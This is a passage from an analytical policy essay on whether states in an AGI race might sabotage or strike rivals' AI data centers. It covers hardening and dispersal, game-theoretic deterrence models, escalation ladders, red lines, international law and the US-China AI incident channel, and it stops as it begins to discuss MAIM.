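Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, divides the ways to avert attacks on AGI development into protecting the program, threatening the attacker, and reassuring the rival. Hardening, dispersal and concealment are forms of protection, which works by making an attack look unlikely to succeed.

Protection costs money and slows the program even if nobody ever attacks. Mueller also warns that it may achieve little if it leaves weak points, because attackers can target those. Protection also deters poorly when attackers have little to lose, so hackers may keep trying even if they will probably fail.

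Threats can cost less than physical protection, since the United States already pays for armed forces to deter China. But a threat to destroy a rival's data centers in return may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it might accept that loss if the leader lost more valuable data centers. A threat to answer a small attack with much heavier punishment is hard to believe, and no threat of punishment works well against an attacker who expects to stay anonymous.

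A state can reassure its rival by sharing technology, being open about its projects, or promising benefits that continue only while peace lasts. It can even leave its data centers exposed so that the rival knows it could stop them if necessary. Mueller thinks this would be difficult for the United States, whose AI industry is large, has plenty of spare capacity and belongs to several private companies.

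A state can't fully protect its data centers while leaving them exposed to reassure its rival. Openness about technology may also reassure a rival, but it makes the rival more capable. Mueller finds fewer such conflicts in resilience, the ability to keep working after an attack, because a spare data center doesn't threaten anyone. He also recommends getting better at identifying attackers, which makes threats of punishment more believable without making anyone else less safe.

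Frelinger and Mueller base their "AGI Rideout" strategy on resilience. In nuclear strategy, a force rides out an attack if enough of it survives to retaliate. Under AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. The priority is to avoid disaster however AI develops, while keeping as many long-term options open as possible. The strategy is not a plan to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

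Such a strategy would need the cooperation of companies that may not want to pay for it. Mueller expects private firms to resist measures that make them less efficient unless the government convinces them of the danger. A company that builds one large campus instead of ten small ones saves money and trains its models sooner, but the country bears much of the risk.

### Does hardening prevent an attack or provoke one?

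Hendrycks and colleagues object that hardening can itself alarm rivals and provoke an attack. A rival may take a half-built bunker as evidence that its owner is planning a bid for dominance, and it knows that an attack will be harder once the bunker is finished.

Iran's Fordow site, built inside a mountain, created this kind of deadline. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity", in which its nuclear program would be too well protected for Israel to stop. This increased the pressure on Israel to act quickly, but Israel didn't attack Iran's nuclear sites from the air until 2025. A deadline can make governments talk about attacking, but they may still let it pass.

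Michael Mazarr replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that nuclear peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to strike first without facing retaliation. He wants the United States to disperse, defend and harden its AI infrastructure so that a rival has nothing to gain by attacking it. Under his proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs.

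The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because a missile submarine that survives a first strike can retaliate, while a surviving data center only lets the rival continue its AI program. If the attacker fears that program and expects the data center to survive a later strike, it may have a reason to strike before the defences are ready.

A simple example shows when each side of this argument is right. Suppose a strike has a 60% chance of stopping a project now, but only 20% once the owner has hardened it. The rival gains 1 unit from stopping a dangerous project and nothing from stopping a harmless one. It loses 0.3 units by striking either way.

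Without hardening, the rival does better to wait if it expects to learn in time whether the project is dangerous. With hardening under way, waiting is worth nothing, because a later strike would bring an average benefit of at most 0.2 against a loss of 0.3. The rival therefore has to decide now. If q is its estimate of the probability that the project is dangerous, striking is worth 0.6q − 0.3, so it attacks if q is above 50%. If q is lower, it leaves the project alone, even if it later learns that the project is dangerous.

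Hardening is therefore safest when rivals still think a dangerous project is unlikely. A government that starts digging after its rivals are already frightened may provoke the attack it fears. Weaker protection is less provocative, but it leaves the rival able to attack later. If hardening lowers an attack's chance of success only to 40%, the rival can wait unless q is above 60%.

### If only missiles would work

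Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply a similar argument to cybersecurity. A leading AI project could use many AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws, and AI surveillance could make it harder for saboteurs to get inside. A rival would then have no mild way to stop the project and would have to either accept it or fire missiles. They call this situation dangerously unstable.

The argument that strong cybersecurity would push rivals toward missile strikes is less convincing if cyberattacks couldn't have stopped the project anyway. Hacking alone would probably delay a well-run program by weeks or a few months, so a government that wanted to gain a year would already be considering missile strikes. Strong cybersecurity would mainly matter to a rival content with a short delay, which might well do nothing rather than start a war.

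If a laboratory's computers are insecure enough for a rival state to corrupt a training run, that state and others could probably steal the model too. The laboratory therefore has good reason to improve its cybersecurity, even if its government wants to keep the rival from feeling cornered. The government can make that less likely in other ways, such as letting the rival see enough of the program to judge whether it is a threat.

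Missiles may also become less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in distributed training will eventually make large data centers unnecessary for pushing AI beyond its current frontier. An attacker would then have no small set of buildings to destroy. A rival could therefore face another deadline to act, though its date would be unclear if training methods changed gradually.

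### Defences that lower the temptation

Keeping copies of code and model weights in several secure places is among the cheapest defences. The copies let a program resume after an attack without making it look more dangerous to a rival. Spare power equipment and the ability to move work between existing sites have much the same effect. None of these measures requires conspicuous construction, so a government can adopt them even when its rivals are already nervous.

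Dispersing new data centers also reduces the temptation to strike, if the sites can work together and the attacker can't cripple them all by hitting a shared power line or network link. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the Emirati plan as a network of smaller, hardened sites. A country with too few chips may be less willing to disperse them, because it can't spare the computing speed it would lose. China has more to gain than the United States from spreading its chips out, because its sites are easier to strike, but CSIS expects it to concentrate them.

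## When does a trailing power have reason to strike first?

A trailing power that can't protect its AI program may decide to attack before the leader does. Its strike could be preemptive, to stop an attack it believes is imminent, or preventive, to stop one it expects later. The two can be hard to tell apart in a crisis, because a government that expects a rival to disable its program eventually is quick to see signs that the attack is coming now.

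### Reciprocal fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear alone could lead two sides to attack when neither wanted a war. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives the example of an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is frightened enough to shoot first.

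Schelling modeled surprise attack as a game between two sides. Each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it surprises the other, −0.5 if the other surprises it, and 0 if both attack at the same time. Neither side would choose to attack a peaceful rival. But if there is a probability P that the rival will attack anyway, through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden wish for war, waiting is worth 1 − 1.5P and attacking is worth 0.5 − 0.5P. Waiting is therefore better as long as P is below 50%.

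In this game, if both sides know that both probabilities are below 50%, neither has a reason to attack, and worrying about the other's fears does not create one. If either probability is above 50%, both sides attack, without a gradual spiral of fear.

Schelling did find a spiral when he added warning systems that make mistakes. A government that becomes more afraid of an attack demands less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to start a war over a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Just as Schelling's warning system might mistake a seagull for a bomber, an AI laboratory whose training run keeps failing would have trouble telling sabotage from a software bug.

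*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) shows that fear can also spread when neither side knows how much the other dislikes war. In its model, each country's leader knows only their own cost of attacking. Suppose this cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120, attacking a peaceful rival brings a gain of 10, and failing to attack an aggressive one brings a loss of 100. Only leaders with costs below 10, about 8% of them, want to attack whatever the rival does. But leaders with slightly higher costs attack because they might be facing one of these, which gives leaders with still higher costs a reason to attack too. In the end, all leaders with costs below 40 attack, or a third of the total.

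Baliga and Sjöström found that talking can almost eliminate this danger if truly aggressive leaders are rare, even though leaders can send any message without penalty. They also found that a third party can make the two sides fear each other again with well-chosen provocations.

### The follower's calculation

Suppose a follower puts the chance that the leader will disable it at q, and its loss if that happens at L. Striking first has a chance s of preventing the loss, and it costs K, including any retaliation. The follower strikes if

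s × q × L > K

If L is 100, s is 0.5 and K is 15, the follower strikes only when q is above 30%. The strike would save it 10 on average when q is 20%, which is less than K, and 20 when q is 40%.

The leader's preparations raise q, even if the leader regards them as precautions. Suppose q rises from 20% to 26% when the follower discovers that American hackers have gained access to its power grid. The follower is not yet ready to strike, but it puts its own hackers and missile forces on alert. The leader sees this and prepares further. If each new round of preparations raises q by half as much as the last, q rises to 29% and then to 30.5%, and the follower strikes. If each round raises q by only 30% as much as the last, q never reaches 29% and the follower holds back.

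The leader may reason the same way about the follower's alert, so it could strike first even if the follower would not have attacked.

Schelling concluded that a state can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying to improve its rival's warning system. The physicist Leo Szilard went further, according to *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, an online discussion of Schelling's book. He suggested that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, since they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it is not preparing an attack. China would not get that reassurance from an American laboratory with perfect security. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney thinks shared knowledge of AI capabilities would probably make war less likely, but warns that a state might become more worried as it learns more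 about its rival's progress.

### Root's games of sabotage

Root models the AGI race as a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, both countries act once, at the same time. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage no matter what its rival does, so both choose it.

Two countries that can sabotage each other's AI programs face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for example, that each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by sabotaging, getting 4 rather than 3 if its rival cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if its rival sabotages.

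Root found that cooperation becomes even harder if AGI might suddenly produce "wonder weapons", if the game is repeated, or if either side can strike preemptively. The result for repeated games is slightly surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a betrayal in the next round. But a country can't retaliate once a wonder weapon or a first strike has disabled it.

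Cooperation becomes possible again when Root adds the growing dangers that AGI poses to both countries. In the illustration, suppose that any sabotage makes the race more reckless and lowers both countries' payoffs by 2. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival now gets 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Mutual sabotage also remains stable, because a country under attack gets −1 if it responds in kind and −2 if it doesn't. The shared danger therefore gives each government a reason to cooperate, but only if it expects the other to do the same.

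*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that a greater shared danger doesn't give either state in an AGI race a reason to wait. The paper uses "preemption" to mean racing ahead, not attacking. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits will probably survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive it is to strike first. In the paper's AGI race, waiting does nothing to reduce the risk of a catastrophe because the rival keeps racing, and a state that waits expects the winner to dominate it completely.

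These results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what one country's restraint can achieve. If China stopped and the United States did not, China would still face most of the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and pausing and calculates how high the costs must be before a pause is in a state's own interest. Two states are more likely to pause together if each can check that the other has stopped.

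### Would China attack?

Delaney breaks the case for a Chinese attack into premises and gives a probability for each. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would no longer be a great power. China might fear either a rapidly growing American lead or a superintelligence that the Americans could not control.

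Delaney thinks China would probably notice in time, because it has capable spies and American laboratories are unlikely to keep them out. He also expects the decisive period to last months or years. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so an advance could catch the government unprepared. Even a government with good intelligence about what a laboratory has built may not be able to tell how the technology will change the balance of power.

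Delaney then estimates a roughly 60% chance that a frightened China would attack and cause a delay of at least six months. China would have little reason to trust American promises, given Washington's history of overthrowing governments it opposed. But it might fear escalation, or expect to catch up by stealing and copying American models. Missile strikes would also be a drastic step, though less so if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

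Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 42% chance that China both fears American superintelligence and significantly delays it. Delaney estimates a 60% chance that Washington would then back down rather than risk a world war, so the chance of all three is about 25%.

The total depends heavily on the first estimate, the chance that China expects to be disempowered. If that chance is 30% instead of 70%, the total falls to about 11%. Delaney believes a country that built superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. A commenter on his essay about AI and war, who had also investigated the question, put the chance below 10% and expected most governments to be sceptical too.

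### Reasons to hold back

Nuclear weapons, limited military reach and the prospect of retaliation each change one number in the follower's calculation.

| Assumptions (L = 100, s = 0.5 and K = 15, except as stated) | The follower strikes if q is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 30% |
| Nuclear weapons limit the loss to 50 | 60% |
| Weaker reach cuts the strike's chance of success to 0.25 | 60% |
| Likely retaliation raises the cost to 40 | 80% |
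| All three | It never strikes |

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues explains how nuclear weapons can protect weaker countries. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the US population, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. China could likewise lose the AI race badly and still be too dangerous to conquer. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal.

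China's limited reach across the Pacific lowers s for a missile strike. Its shortage of chips raises K, because it would struggle to replace any chips that American retaliation destroyed.

A follower may also benefit from the leader's success. Mueller, in the same collection, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it could, and then put the technology to better use. Attacking American laboratories would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Reasons like these fit Burdette and Demelash's judgement that states are less likely to attack to prevent an AGI monopoly than to preserve one.

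None of this guarantees restraint, because a government weighs the risks of attacking against what it expects to happen if it waits. Mueller cites Japan, which went to war with the much stronger United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation. An American oil embargo was steadily reducing Japan's ability to fight, so its leaders thought waiting would leave them worse off. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might reason the same way.

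### When the follower is wrong

The follower acts on its own estimate of q, which may be very wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because it believed Iraq had weapons programs that no longer existed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how Washington could calm exaggerated fears of American AI.

A rival might doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. If a follower thinks these are 80%, 80% and 60% likely, their combined probability, q, is about 38% and the follower strikes. If Washington can reduce the last figure to 40%, q falls to about 26% and the follower holds back. American leaders could therefore prevent a strike by making the follower somewhat less afraid, without having to prove that they were harmless.

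The leading power may find it difficult to convince a rival that it won't use its lead to dominate. An aggressive government could make the same promises as a peaceful one and break them once it had the advantage. A sincere president might also change their mind once domination became possible, or have a successor with other plans.

Rivals may not distinguish between American companies and the American government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power after its AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. But he notes that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate because they want investment, and that they influence opinion more than the US government does.

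Beliefs about AGI may affect how much force officials would support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought that getting AGI first would bring a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

Disbelief in superintelligence could keep the peace for a while. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but also leave them complacent about losing control of AI. In *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), the retired American general Jack Shanahan describes decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". A government that suddenly went from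 dismissing AI to fearing it might have little time to check whether the fear was justified.

### Nuclear powers without a leading AI program

Delaney points out that Russia may have a stronger motive than China to attack because it has no other way to compete in AI. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* also predicts that Vladimir Putin would threaten sabotage if the United States approached superintelligence. Russia has far fewer AI data centers than China, so a threat to destroy them in return would not deter it much. The United States would have to threaten something else that Russia values. But Russia's large nuclear arsenal gives it strong protection against an American attack, so it has less reason to panic.

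States with smaller arsenals might worry more about AI that helps an enemy find their weapons. Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on undersea sensors tenfold. By 2040, the technology would have advanced as much as it otherwise would in a century, and submarines might be much easier to find. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. It is unlikely to attack an American AI program, but it could have reason to fear a Russian or Chinese one. Pakistan and North Korea depend heavily on mobile land-based missiles, which better surveillance might also expose.

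These states have safer options than attacking a data center, such as making their nuclear weapons harder to find or stop. Fearon notes that Russia's concern about American missile defences appears to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. He accepts that such measures could be dangerous as well as expensive. For example, a state might decide to launch its missiles at the first warning of an attack, leaving it little time to discover a false alarm.

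A weaker state could also get the leading powers to fight each other. Schelling mentions Arthur Lee Burns's work on "catalytic war", in which a third party provokes a war between two others through an act whose author is unclear. A government that feared both American and Chinese AI could sabotage an American data center with a cyberattack and leave evidence pointing to China. The evidence would only have to mislead American investigators for a few days.

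## How could an attack on AI infrastructure escalate, and can red lines limit it?

A small attack on a data center could lead to a war that neither government wanted if each side responded to the other's last attack with a slightly more severe one. Strategists call this range of hostile acts, ranked from least to most severe, an escalation ladder. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn popularised the idea in *On Escalation* (1965) with a ladder of 44 rungs. Writers on AI usually propose shorter ladders that range from spying to missile strikes.

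### The rungs

The table combines the acts that Hendrycks and colleagues, Delaney and other writers discuss. The replies are estimates based on how governments have reacted to similar acts.

| Act | What the victim would see | Could it name the attacker? | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Usually nothing for months | Often, but late | Sanctions, expelled diplomats, better security |
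| Covert interference | Failed training runs or weak models, which a bug could also cause | Only with luck or a good spy | An internal investigation, perhaps secret sabotage in return |
| Open cyberattack | Sites offline, data gone | Probably, within weeks | Sanctions or a similar cyberattack |
| Economic measures | A published ban on chips, minerals or services | Yes | A matching ban |
| Strikes on remote data centers | Fires and wreckage | Almost certainly for missiles, less surely for drones | Strikes on the attacker's bases or data centers |
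| Strikes on chip plants | Wrecked factories and a worldwide chip shortage | Almost certainly | Strikes on the attacker's homeland, perhaps with allies joining in |
| General war | Attacks across the country | Yes | Anything up to nuclear weapons |

Governments can escalate in a different order. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and no open cyberattack preceded the restrictions.

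Espionage rarely escalates. In 2020, Russian intelligence spent about nine months inside American government networks after getting in through SolarWinds software updates. The United States responded with sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. But a hacker who can copy a model's weights can often corrupt them too, so a laboratory that finds an intruder in its training network may not know whether the intruder meant to steal the model or sabotage it.

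Covert interference also makes it easy to blame the wrong country. Hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea left false clues pointing to North Korea, and the United States later charged Russian military officers with the attack. In an exercise that Predd and colleagues ran four times, participants had to advise a US president after a global cyberattack. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that acts quickly may attack a bystander, but it may suffer more damage if it waits for better evidence.

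Even an air attack can leave some doubt about who was responsible. In September 2019, drones and missiles cut Saudi Arabia's oil output by about half. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran. Neither government responded with air strikes.

The chance of reaching general war depends heavily on where a crisis starts on the escalation ladder. Suppose each attack has a 30% chance of provoking a response one rung higher. Covert interference, five rungs below general war, would then have about a 0.2% chance of leading to it. A strike on a remote data center, only two rungs below, would have a 9% chance. If the chance at each rung were 60%, those figures would rise to about 8% and 36%.

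A real crisis could be more dangerous because it might skip the intermediate steps of escalation. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI-enabled hostile acts short of war could turn a minor crisis directly into a major one. Patell and Guest also suggest that adversaries might risk nuclear war to avoid an existential threat to their sovereignty.

### Why the damage spreads

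Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers kept far from cities so that a strike would kill few bystanders. Distance would not protect people who depend on the computers, however. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that armed forces share data centers with civilians. An attack meant only to stop a training run might also cut off an army's communications, and the victim might mistake this for the start of an invasion.

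Cyberattacks can spread further than the attackers intend. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It also crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk, disrupted American hospitals, and did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide.

Armed forces can also use computers in neutral countries. UNIDIR warns that a country at war might attack data centers far from the fighting to cut off its enemy's cloud services, and so bring new countries into the war.

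Attacking chip plants to slow a rival's AI program makes it even harder to keep a conflict between two countries, because the attacker could end up at war with the rival's allies. A strike on TSMC's plants in Taiwan would be an attack on Taiwan, which the United States might decide to defend. South Korean companies make most of the advanced memory that AI chips need, and the United States has had a defence treaty with South Korea since 1953.

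### What makes a red line work

A red line is an act that a state has said it would answer with force, or that others believe it would. It works best if the rival knows about it in advance and believes the threat, and if both sides can tell when someone has crossed it.

It is hard to keep rivals believing that a red line will be enforced. In August 2012, President Obama said that moving or using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later, the Syrian government killed hundreds of people near Damascus with nerve gas. Obama asked Congress to approve a strike, but it looked likely to refuse. Russia and the United States then arranged for Syria to give up about 1,300 tons of declared chemicals. The threat achieved a lot without a strike, but Syria used nerve gas again in 2017, and the United States responded by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base.

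*Refining MAIM*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt advanced AI development, argues that red lines for AI are unclear and that rivals can't monitor them. Monitoring is the main problem with a compute threshold, because a government can't count a rival's computing operations from outside and would have to act on imperfect intelligence. Suppose a rival has 1,000 sites, 5% of them break the limit, and analysts flag 80% of those and 10% of the rest. They would flag 40 sites that break the limit and 95 that don't, so about 70% of the alarms would be false. A rival may also doubt that anyone would start a war over a training run slightly above the limit.

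A ban on automated AI research would more directly address what governments fear, since such research could suddenly widen a lead. In 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and help. But AI systems take over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a laboratory crosses the line.

Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous research would work. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A score on a particular test is easy to check but may be a poor sign of whether AI is about to improve itself rapidly. A broad definition might cover ordinary software that makes other programs run faster. Another researcher called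 red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy" and still saw some value in them.

Rivals would also find it hard to tell whether a laboratory had automated its research, since doing so produces no seismic signal like that of a nuclear test. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress toward superintelligence is harder than supporters of sabotage threats admit.

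A red line against physical attacks on data centers in a country's own territory is much more promising. Both sides would know within hours that a strike had happened, and a threat to retaliate for an attack on the homeland is credible. The red line would restrict only missile strikes on AI programs, not the programs themselves. It would also need to cover awkward cases, such as cutting a data center's power lines or hitting an American company's buildings abroad.

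India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992. They fought for four days in May 2025 without any confirmed attack on a listed site. The United States and China could exchange similar lists of data centers, though both might be reluctant to list their most important ones. The lists would have to exclude sites with major military uses, or the agreement might not survive the start of a war.

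### What governments have said

Most official statements about striking data centers have come from countries already at war. Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in March and also listed sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and other companies as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure" that it might attack, according to The Intercept (2026).

Iran's opponents seem to have done much the same. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in Tehran, including one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. On 11 March the UN Security Council voted 13–0 to demand that Iran stop attacking its Gulf neighbours. An NDTV opinion piece criticizes the resolution for addressing missile and drone strikes but not the wider use of technology as a weapon and a target.

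The United States has not publicly threatened a specific response to attacks on its AI industry. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls this a significant gap and proposes a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials, with a shorter and deliberately vaguer public warning. The plan would commit the United States to responses such as sanctions if a state stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure. A vague warning leaves a president room to back down, but it may lead a rival to think a limited strike would go unanswered.

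The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an older statement of American policy, said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear attack on civilian infrastructure. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first.

The two countries have agreed on one relevant principle. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including both of them, said that states should not use cyberattacks to damage critical infrastructure in violation of international law. The principle is voluntary, and each country decides which of its infrastructure is critical.

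### When would a strike be legal?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, and Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. A missile strike that destroyed a large data center would almost certainly qualify. Many governments accept that a cyberattack could also qualify if it did comparable physical damage. Corrupting a training run probably would not. The United States holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence, so it might claim a right to fight back after a less severe attack than other governments would require.

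Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before it is attacked. Those who think it may usually apply a test from an 1837 dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An attack on a training run that might produce a dangerous model months later would clearly fail this test. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

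Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that sabotage can be a proportionate defence. They were answering Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja have a fair moral point about a rival that really is about to seize complete power. Their argument is weak as a reading of current law, because the UN Charter refers to armed attacks, and a government can rarely prove what a rival will do with an unfinished model. Any state could use the same reasoning to justify bombing a competitor.

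Once a war has begun, different rules determine which buildings an army may attack. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data center becomes a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The military has to be using it or planning to. Having once been used by a company to train a military model doesn't make it a target. Most lawyers say an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant to identify the data centers' military role, but the law requires an attacker to establish that role before attacking.

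The hardest cases involve buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel consider the whole building a military target, so in their view an attacker need not count the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must weigh that loss against the military gain. Under both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths, such as those caused by a hospital losing a vital service, but not the inconvenience of a failed banking app. Attackers may struggle to foresee such effects because outsiders seldom know which services a data center runs.

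The American view would make it easier to justify attacking a Chinese data center during a war over Taiwan. It would also help China justify attacking American commercial data centers, since the Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China held their last official AI dialogue of the Biden years in May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that more than two years then passed without another. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. In New York on 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

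The leaders accepted the idea at their Washington summit later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements of a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

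Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A similar agreement in 2024 covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

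EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the two leaders will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on what they learn.

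Bessent described warnings that each country would send about serious incidents with its own models. Either government could also use the channel to ask about suspected sabotage, such as whether American hackers had caused a fire at a Chinese data center. But a government would deny sabotage it had committed, and it might be unable to disprove a false suspicion without revealing what its spies know. The military memorandum may matter more once missiles are involved.

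### Ways to stop climbing

Hotlines have helped when both sides wanted to avoid a war. During the Cuban missile crisis, an important letter from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy, and the two countries set up a direct link the following year. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off to help it. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were not going to fight Soviet or Egyptian forces. A government could use a hotline in the same way to explain why it had suddenly disconnected its data centers or put its hackers on alert.

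China has often refused to answer American calls during a crisis. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the US ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. American officials see such calls as a way to prevent accidents, while Chinese officials have worried that reliable hotlines make it safer for American forces to operate near China. Beijing could also refuse to answer a hotline for AI crises if it thought the hotline made sabotage less risky for Washington.

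A call between the Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations led to a ceasefire in May 2025. By then, both governments had hit targets they could present as a success, and the United States was pressing them to stop.

Limited aims can also contain a war if the other side believes they are limited. In 1950, American-led forces drove the North Koreans out of South Korea and then advanced toward the Chinese border, and China entered the war. Both sides later limited their aims, but heavy losses continued for more than two years before the fighting ended in 1953, close to where it had begun. An attacker that hit one data center and said it wanted nothing more would have similar trouble convincing its victim.

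A limited reply may be easier to recognize as limited than a limited attack. After American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar but gave advance notice, and nobody died. Trump announced a ceasefire within hours. It stopped that escalation but did not settle the underlying dispute, and it lasted only until the following February.

An offer to negotiate can address the dispute itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds AI that can do nearly all remote work, and China threatens war unless American development stops. The two governments instead agree to a slowdown that China can verify. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States, which has about 80% of the world's AI chips in the scenario. China might also receive older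 American models or a share of the economic gains. An American president would find this one-sided inspection hard to accept, but might prefer it to a nuclear crisis.

Iran's nuclear program offers some evidence that a deal can achieve more than sabotage. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Under its 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran removed about 13,000 and shipped out most of its enriched uranium, and inspectors could verify both steps. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year.

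## Could mutual threats of sabotage deter a race?

Iran's nuclear deal came after years of sabotage. Governments might reach a deal on AI while sabotage is still only a threat, and Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a strategy based on this hope in March 2025. It includes limiting the spread of advanced chips and dangerous AI, and staying competitive in AI. Most of the criticism has focused on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the part meant to keep great powers from racing to superintelligence through the threat of sabotage.

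### The reasoning behind MAIM

MAIM is based on the fear, described earlier, that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether or not the rival controlled it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a government with this fear to act before the rival finishes building it.

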